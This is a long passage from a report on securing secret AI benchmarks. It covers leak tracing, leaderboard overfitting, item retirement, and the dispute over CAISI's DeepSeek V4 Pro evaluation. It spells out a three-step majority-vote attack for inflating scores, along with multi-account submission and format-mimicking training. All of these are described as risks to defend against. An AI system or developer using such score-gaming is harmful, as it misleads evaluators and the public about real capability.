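Suppose ten members hold copies and 20 leaked items turn up on a website. All 20 should match the copy of the member they came from. The chance that all 20 also match the copy of at least one of the other nine members is less than 1 in 100,000. With only five leaked items, that chance is about 25%, which is far too high to accuse anyone.

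If a model's answers are the only evidence, versions with different numbers should detect leaks better than versions with different wording. A model that gives version A's answer to version B may well have memorised version A, since the memorising models in the MATH experiment failed when the numbers changed. However, a larger model might work out both answers correctly even if one version had leaked.

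Small differences in wording between members' copies can identify the wrong member as the source of a leak, because a model exposed to one version may produce the other, as with WinoGrande's paired sentences. A thief could also hide the source by paraphrasing the items, or two members could compare their copies and remove the differences.

Even a perfect match doesn't prove that a member broke the rules. If the member tested a model through its developer's interface, the developer received that member's version as a normal part of testing. The custodian therefore has to compare the leaked copy with its records of test runs. If the member never ran the leaked items, the leak more likely came from the member's staff, contractors or computers.

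Each extra version also costs money and must be as hard as the original, or members' scores won't be comparable. At the $200 per draft assumed earlier, reviewing a second version of all 960 expert questions would cost $192,000. Reviewing second versions of only 50 would cost $10,000, but a random leak of 20 questions would then include only about one of those 50. Separate versions make most sense for items that members hold themselves, because if the custodian runs every test, there are no members' copies to trace.

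### What developers can learn from scores

A developer can also improve its score without getting the correct answers. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, study contests in which competitors receive the questions, submit answers as often as they like and see a score each time. Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer. A competitor who knows nothing about the subject can then cheat in three steps:

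1. Submit many random sets of answers and record their scores.
2. Keep the sets that got at least half the answers right.
3. For each question, submit the answer that appears most often in those sets.

Most of the sets the competitor keeps have, by luck, slightly more right answers than wrong ones, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. After k scores on n items, the final score can be too high by an amount that grows roughly with √(k ÷ n). Four times as many scores can double the error, while four times as many items halves it.

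Blum and Hardt simulated this attack on a contest with 12,000 hidden answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The attacker's final submission scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

This is the worst case. Blum and Hardt also examined a real contest on judging photo quality, in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions and 3,600 items counted towards the public score. They found little overfitting, possibly because many competitors only checked whether a new method was clearly better than their last.

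The attack requires a developer to recognise the items and choose its answers one by one. A developer that receives the prompts on its own servers could do this, but might find it easier to solve the questions directly. With safety prompts, it could use the scores to learn which answers a secret judge accepts.

An enclave prevents this attack, but it doesn't stop a developer from trying many versions of a model and keeping the best. If 27 versions each have a true score of 76%, and their results on 500 items vary independently, the best will appear to score about 80%. With k versions and n items, this error grows roughly with √(log k ÷ n), much more slowly than the error from the attack, because the developer is only choosing the luckiest result.

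### One limit for the whole pool

A developer can combine the scores it gets from different members. Suppose each member tests the developer's model ten times on the same 500 yes-or-no items and reports every score to the developer. The table shows how high a model that only guesses could appear to score after the majority-vote attack.

| Members | Scores the developer receives | Apparent score of a guessing model |
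|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 53% |
| 3 | 30 | 56% |
| 6 | 60 | 58% |
| 10 | 100 | 60% |

Together, the ten members have tripled the error, though each may think that ten scores are harmless. The custodian should therefore set one limit for each developer and count every member's tests towards it. Published scores should also count, since the developer can read them.

The limit must also cover a developer's subsidiaries and partners. The organisers of ToothFairy2, a medical imaging contest, counted only each team's latest submission. They later found accounts with identical scores on so many test cases that they suspected one group of using several accounts. The suspected group did not reply, and the organisers removed the duplicates before working out the final ranking. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* quotes their description of the case. If a developer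 could approach ten members separately, it could get around the limit without false accounts.

MLCommons refuses to run AILuminate on demand (row 046), which slows repeated attempts. But it had not set a very low limit on the number of tests per developer (row 024). It also committed to retesting systems periodically, which helps detect unannounced changes but gives developers more results.

Under Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, the organiser releases a new score only if it beats the best score released so far by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the old best. Suppose the released best is 75% and the margin is 3 points. The organiser reports 75% for a version that scores 77%, and 78% for one that scores 79%. Going from 100 scores to 10,000 raises the Ladder's guaranteed limit on the error by only about a quarter. With ordinary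 scoring, the possible error grows tenfold, unless it reaches the top of the scale first.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that exploits the exact scores the Ladder releases when someone sets a new best. It proposes LadderBoot, which instead releases an estimate from a random resampling of the items. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) adds randomness to the Ladder and proves a better limit on the error. For 500 items, the new limit is about a third lower if we ignore the constants in the two formulas.

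A safety institute can't just use the Ladder for its public reports, because the Ladder doesn't show when scores fall. If a new model scores 60% after an earlier one scored 75%, the Ladder still returns 75%. Members need to see the true result immediately, and the public may too. The custodian could give members exact scores, send developers only the Ladder's replies and publish broad grades. But publishing too many grades would undo some of the benefit. Grading each of AILuminate's twelve hazards on a five-band scale can reveal about twice as much information as a single exact score on 12,000 prompts.

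### How ARC replaced its old set

By 2024, the ARC Prize organisers had reported roughly 10,000 scores on 100 private tasks, which makes √(k ÷ n) equal to 10. No score can be wrong by more than 1, or 100 percentage points, so the rule offered no protection against a determined attacker. This doesn't show that anyone carried out the attack, but the organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

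The organisers released ARC-AGI-2, with its two hidden sets of 120 tasks, in March 2025. During that year's contest, competitors saw scores only from the semi-private set. They made 15,154 entries in about seven months, more than all the scores reported on the old set. Without the separate private set, the organisers would have had the same problem within a year.

New tasks in the same format solved only part of the problem. The foundation's report on its next test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how a model can be trained for a secret set even if the set never leaks. A developer has a model invent tasks like the public ones, solve them and check the solutions automatically. The developer then trains the model on the successful reasoning and repeats the process, perhaps with millions of tasks. If the secret tasks closely resemble the public ones, the model will have practised on tasks similar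 to almost all of them.

The foundation believes this happened with its first two tests, though it can't tell whether developers did it deliberately or how much it raised scores. Comparing used and unused items would not detect it, because the practice helps equally with both.

The third test, released in 2026, replaced static puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The foundation now recommends that secret tasks differ substantially from any public examples. It also checks that its games differ from one another. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

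A custodian therefore needs two kinds of new items. Reserve items should closely match the ones in use, but items for the next version of the test should look different, so that practice on the old format is less useful. The ARC Prize Foundation plans a new version roughly every year.

### When to retire items

A custodian should retire an item as soon as it appears in public or the custodian learns that a developer has kept it. The custodian can also limit how many runs each item is used in, since at the 1% risk per run assumed earlier, an item has about a 10% chance of having leaked after ten runs. Items that every leading model answers correctly can also be retired, because they no longer help to tell those models apart.

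Some items need replacing because the facts have changed. NitiBench, the predecessor of NitiBench+, used Thai laws as they stood in 2024. Two years later, 2.3% of the citations in its main set no longer matched the law. A model that answered from the current law could lose marks for a correct answer, even if the items had stayed secret.

Items last longer if the custodian uses only some of them at a time. With 20 runs a year, rotating through a 960-question pool one quarter per run would cut each question's yearly chance of leaking from 18% to 5%. One leak would also spoil only 240 questions. But the margin of error on a 10% failure rate would double, from 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points.

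Before replacing a batch, the custodian should run the old and new items side by side on several models. Otherwise, people may mistake a harder test for a drop in the models' ability.

A reserve can be larger than the test and still have too few questions in some fields to replace it. NitiBench+ has 672 items in reserve to replace its 500 test items if they leak. The test contains 29 or 30 questions from each of 17 fields of law, and the public set follows the same pattern. Securities and finance has only 56 questions in the whole benchmark, so the reserve can have almost none left in that field. The researchers would have to write more securities and finance questions before they could build a matching test.

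That reserve has also had some use. A commercial model turned the court decisions into test items, the researchers ran all 1,670 items on their 13 open-weight models, and three other commercial models graded the answers. This doesn't mean the reserve has leaked, but its items have passed through systems that the researchers may not control. A stricter reserve would stay off every model until someone needed it.

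### What to do after a suspected leak

The members should agree on a procedure before they need it. A sensible order is:

1. Freeze the suspect items. The custodian stops all tests that use them and preserves the records of who opened them and where they ran. It does this even if the evidence is weak, because a few days' delay costs less than further exposures.
2. Tell the members. One of them may be about to rely on a result from those items. The notice should identify items by number, so that it doesn't spread the text any further.
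3. Test for a leak. The custodian compares old and unused items, runs the control models and checks any decoys or separate versions. It sets the threshold before it sees the results. Someone without a stake in the outcome should review the evidence. At the ARC Prize Foundation, the board recommends what to do about a suspected violation after taking advice from an independent academic panel.
4. Retire the leaked items. Harmless ones can go into a public practice set. Questions that could help someone build a weapon should stay secret even though they are useless for testing. If the evidence remains unclear, the custodian can keep the items out of official tests until it has a better answer.
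5. Correct the published results. If nobody can date the leak, every affected score since the last clean check is in doubt, so regular checks reduce the number of corrections. MLCommons requires anyone who publishes results from a withdrawn version of AILuminate to label them "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making".
6. Replace the items from the reserve and order more. The custodian then retests the most important models, starting with any whose release depended on a doubtful score.
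7. Charge for the replacements under the rules the members agreed on when they joined. This comes last because a dispute over money could delay the warning and the corrections.

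## Making results credible to people who cannot see the items

Even if nothing leaks, a secret test is useful only if people believe its results. Most people who read the results will never see the items, and some have reason to distrust the tester. CAISI's May 2026 comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, for example, relied partly on tests the public couldn't run.

### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

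CAISI used nine benchmarks in five subjects to estimate that the model was about eight months behind the best American models. The public could run all of them except PortBench and the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. CAISI weighted the subjects equally, and weighted the benchmarks equally within each subject. The last column shows the resulting weights.

| Benchmark | Subject | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Weight |
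|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) | 20% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Programming | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% | 10% |
| PortBench | Programming | **No** | 78% | 60% | 44% | 10% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% | 10% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% | 10% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | **No** | 79% | 63% | 46% | 20% |
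| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% | 6.7% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% | 6.7% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 99% | 94% | 96% | 6.7% |

To combine the scores, CAISI used *item response theory*, a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

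CAISI fitted a formula to the results of 35 models. In this formula, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI put the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. Opus 4.6 got 999 points and DeepSeek's model got 800. But the formula gives each model a single ability for all subjects, so the result depends on which subjects the tester includes. DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, and lost to it by 17 percentage points on ARC-AGI-2.

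In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of their newsletter on open models, Brand and Lambert (2026) attribute the large gap to three tests. CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on DeepSeek's model and estimated the rest, PortBench was private, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards.

A rough calculation supports them. Under CAISI's weights, Opus 4.6's average score is 7.7 percentage points higher than DeepSeek's. Removing the two non-public tests and weighting the remaining subjects equally reduces the gap to 4.0 points. Removing CTF-Archive-Diamond as well reduces it to 0.6 points.

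CAISI could still be right. All three models scored at least 92% on the mathematics tests, which leaves little room for differences, and developers can train on public questions. If DeepSeek's model really is weaker, we would expect to see it on hard secret tests, but an unfair secret test would produce the same pattern.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarks that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". Of the tests that decided the result, PortBench could be run only by the US government, but CAISI lists CTF-Archive as public, and the ARC Prize Foundation runs its own puzzles. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) reports that a later DeepSeek model scored 61.4% on the semi-private set. That score can't confirm CAISI's 46%, because it belongs to a different model, but a private foundation could have contradicted the government.

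CAISI had answered part of the criticism in advance by stating in the evaluation that it committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand and chose none of them because of the results. This is a good defence against the charge of picking tests after seeing the scores. However, CAISI gave no dated list for outsiders to check, and an agency could also commit in advance to tests on which it expects a rival's models to do badly. One of CAISI's charts also weakens the defence, because it compares the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report with benchmarks from CAISI's suite on which DeepSeek's model was behind.

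According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied that it was only about two months behind American models, but the company conceded a lag of roughly three to six months in its technical report. Two of the think tank's fellows put the American lead at about seven months. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A lag of eight months is therefore plausible. CAISI's claim that the gap is widening is more doubtful, since The Decoder cites an independent index on which the gap has stayed fairly steady.

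In July, CAISI used PortBench to challenge another company's claim. The Chinese developer Z.ai had placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 model roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that the model did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, the agency's own uncontaminated programming test. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

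Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also found that GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They used a different set of tests and ran most of them themselves. Brand, one of CAISI's critics, helped them choose the tests and check the work. The matching result makes CAISI's overall method more believable, but Cloutier and colleagues could not check PortBench.

### What outsiders can learn without the items

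A testing body has four main ways to answer such doubts.

| Remedy | What it can establish | What remains in doubt | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the design | What the test measures, and why the tester chose it | Whether the items and scores are right | Developers can practise on the format |
| Publish a fingerprint, then release the items | Nobody changed the items after sealing them | Whether anyone saw them early | The released items need replacing |
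| Let outsiders review a sample | How common faulty items are | Whether the tester ran the test properly | More people read the items |
| Let a second body rerun the test | The score doesn't depend on one tester's honesty or software | Whether the items are sound | Another body can leak the items |

### Publishing the design

Truong and colleagues recommend hiding a benchmark's content and publishing its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching replies to the key, and the method for combining the marks into a score. The design is the ability the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that the test measures it.

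One proposed model for making results credible is the SAT. Its owner, the College Board, publishes detailed specifications, its reasons for testing each skill, and studies of how well scores predict college grades for different groups of students. Outside specialists also check the test for fairness and consistency. Parents can therefore find out whether a high score is meaningful without seeing this year's questions.

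NIST's face-recognition tests are a closer precedent. NIST runs every vendor's software on the same hidden images, often keeps the images secret even after the test, and publishes detailed results. Truong and colleagues rate trust in these tests as high because NIST is neutral and has government backing. CAISI is part of NIST, but government backing is less reassuring when the government is comparing its own country's models with a rival country's.

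In May CAISI said it planned to publish an in-depth description of PortBench, but its July report covers the test in two sentences. Readers learn from them that a model's score is the highest percentage of hidden test cases that its translated program passed. The report also gives the computing budget for each task and a margin of error for each score. DeepSeek's score is 43.8%, with a standard error of 5.4 points. If the standard error for Opus 4.6 is about 4 points, as it is for Opus 4.8, the true gap between it and DeepSeek's model could be anywhere from 3 to 29 points. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

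A full description would include the number of tasks, the programming languages and how CAISI chose the tools to translate. It should also include evidence like the SAT's on college grades, such as a study of whether PortBench scores predict success in translating real software. Brand and Lambert doubt that scores on tests of this kind predict such success. CAISI runs every model in the same simple agent program, while developers train their models to work in more elaborate ones. Brand and Lambert point out that Bun, a real software project, moved from one programming language to another in a change of a million lines, although benchmarks with simple set-ups suggest that models can't do such work. If CAISI released a few sample tasks, outsiders could measure how much a better agent program helps each model.

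The drawback of publishing the design is that developers can build training tasks that closely mimic the test. Cloutier and colleagues warn that this makes it easy to raise scores on public benchmarks, and the ARC Prize Foundation has seen how much practice on a known format can raise scores even when the items stay secret. A model trained on thousands of translated command-line tools would gain a real skill, but a narrower one than its score would suggest.

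Hiding the weights can limit this. Truong and colleagues cite an economic model by Ederer and colleagues in which a tester announces two possible sets of weights and then picks one at random. The person being tested doesn't know which set will apply, so they have to work on everything. This can beat any fully open scheme if they dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the tester does.

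For a public verdict like CAISI's, it is better to keep the choice of weights secret only until the test is over, then publish it with the results. Under Truong and colleagues' definitions, the weights are content, so a tester could keep them secret forever. But Brand and Lambert could identify the decisive tests only because CAISI had published its scores and method.

### Sealing the items and releasing them later

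Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose an occasional public exam whose questions stay secret only until it ends. The organisers would seal the questions and scoring software in an encrypted archive and publish its hash, or digital fingerprint. Developers would commit to a fixed version of their model before anyone outside a small committee saw the questions. The organisers would then run every model with the same software and release everything afterwards, so that anyone could check the archive against the fingerprint and repeat the scoring.

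The proposal would also require organisers to disclose and fix any scoring fault they found during the event, and to run all the models again. It would normally bar people who wrote questions from entering a model in the same round.

Committing to one version prevents a developer from testing many and publishing only the best result. This works well for open-weight models, because the organisers can run the exact files they received. For a closed model, they would have to trust the developer's promise that the model behind its interface hadn't changed.

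The fingerprint proves only that the released questions are the ones the organisers sealed. Someone may still have leaked them before the exam, and the questions may be poor, though readers could judge their quality after the release.

Cruz and Aji disagree with Truong and colleagues about how much to reveal beforehand. They would publish the rules, such as time limits and the format of answers, but keep even the types of task secret. This makes it harder to prepare for a particular test, but outsiders can't object to a badly chosen task until the results are out.

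An exam of this kind needs new questions every time. At the $1,400 assumed earlier for writing and reviewing an expert question, 960 questions would cost about $1.34 million per event. A shared pool could instead release only the items it retires. The pool budgeted earlier already replaces a quarter of its items each year, so releasing the retired ones would not add to writing costs, and readers could check part of the previous year's results.

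To let outsiders check that a released item is the one used in the test, the custodian needs to publish a separate fingerprint for each item before the first test. It should compute each fingerprint from the item plus a long random number, and release that number only with the item. Otherwise, anyone who had obtained or guessed the wording could confirm it by computing the same fingerprint. Questions that could help someone make a weapon would have to stay secret even after retirement, so this check is weakest for some of the most important tests.

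A test's owner also loses less by releasing items later. By November 2026, the newest leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored between about 94% and 96% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The semi-private puzzles now barely distinguish those models, although they still distinguish weaker ones. If the foundation published them, it would lose less than it would have in April, and outsiders could rerun that part of CAISI's evaluation. PortBench scores have more room to rise, since the best in CAISI's July report was 80%.

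### Letting outsiders check a sample

A reviewer who reads some of the items can judge whether they are any good, which a fingerprint cannot show. If 60 randomly chosen items contain no errors, the tester can be 95% confident that less than about 5% of the pool is faulty. At $200 per item, the review would cost $12,000. If the reviewer leaked all 60, replacing them would cost another $84,000.

Such a check would probably have caught the errors in FrontierMath long before its 2026 revision. Errors affected 42% of the problems, so a sample of 60 would have contained about 25 faulty ones. Experts had already vetted the problems, so a new reviewer might also have missed most of the errors, but a reviewer who caught only a fifth of them would still have found about five.

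The tester shouldn't choose the sample, because it could leave out the items it is least sure of. If the tester has published a numbered list of fingerprints, one for each item, the reviewer can pick numbers from the list and check that each item matches its fingerprint. The reviewer should also read the models' replies to those items, since the scoring software can mark correct answers wrong even when the answer key is right.

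Some outside reviews are less thorough. The ARC Prize Foundation has a panel of three academics who review its scoring method, security and publication rules. The foundation says they don't review every result. Their approval is a reason to trust the foundation's procedures, but it can't settle a dispute about a particular model's score.

### Letting a second body rerun the test

CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing the score DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test. DeepSeek can't check CAISI's PortBench score in the same way because it doesn't have the items. If another testing body held a copy, it could run DeepSeek's published weights and see whether it also got about 44%. In the Network's first joint exercise, a similar comparison revealed that wrong settings had caused Singapore's low arithmetic score.

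Sharing therefore makes results more credible as well as saving money. More organisations have used ARC-AGI-2 than PortBench, which makes it less secret but makes its results easier to believe. If CAISI had invented a score, the foundation could have exposed it. CAISI could make comparison easier by also reporting the score under the foundation's official method, which would cost almost nothing.

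Letting a second member hold the items and rerun the test raises the risk of a leak. In the earlier cost model, where each member has a 3% yearly risk, the pool's risk rises from 3% to 5.9%. If the second member paid nothing, the extra risk would cost the first about $87,000 a year. If the two split the bills, each would pay about $670,000 instead of the $1.14 million it would pay alone, so the arrangement that lets someone check the results is also cheaper for each member. Where even one more copy is unacceptable, an enclave's attestation could at least prove which test files and software had run.

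A rerun also requires the same models. DeepSeek's weights are public, but for its July report CAISI tested the abilities of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview with some of their safeguards switched off. The public versions have those safeguards on, so a second body without that access might get lower scores even if neither made a mistake.

The two bodies need to agree beforehand on the settings and on how large a difference would count as a failure to reproduce the score. Few established rules exist for this. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026, acknowledged that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". The Network's guidance, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover how to interpret results, so two members could get the same score and still disagree about what it means.

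Doubters also have to trust the second body. UK AISI would be a natural choice for PortBench, since it already publishes joint assessments with CAISI. It could find an honest mistake, but a reader in Beijing might not regard an institute run by a close American ally as independent. An institute in Singapore might be more convincing to that reader.

A developer can also hire its own evaluator. In *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, reports on a safety evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests itself, DeepSeek had no veto over the findings, and the agreed fee didn't depend on the results. These are good terms, but Concordia AI used its own tests on a later version of the model, so its work can't confirm or refute CAISI's scores.

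A successful rerun also does not prove that a score is right. Suppose a tenth of the answer keys in a shared pool are wrong. A model that truly solves 80% of the questions will score about 72%, so two members who run the test will get matching scores that are both about eight points too low. Repeating the test would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Cruz and Aji describe how researchers removed the faulty questions from GSM8K, a public arithmetic test, and ran several leading models again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original test, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected one. Many institutes could have rerun the original test and agreed that the two models were equally good. A second body that wants to check the conclusion as well as the score should therefore add some items of its own, written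 by different people, and see whether the gap between the models appears there too.
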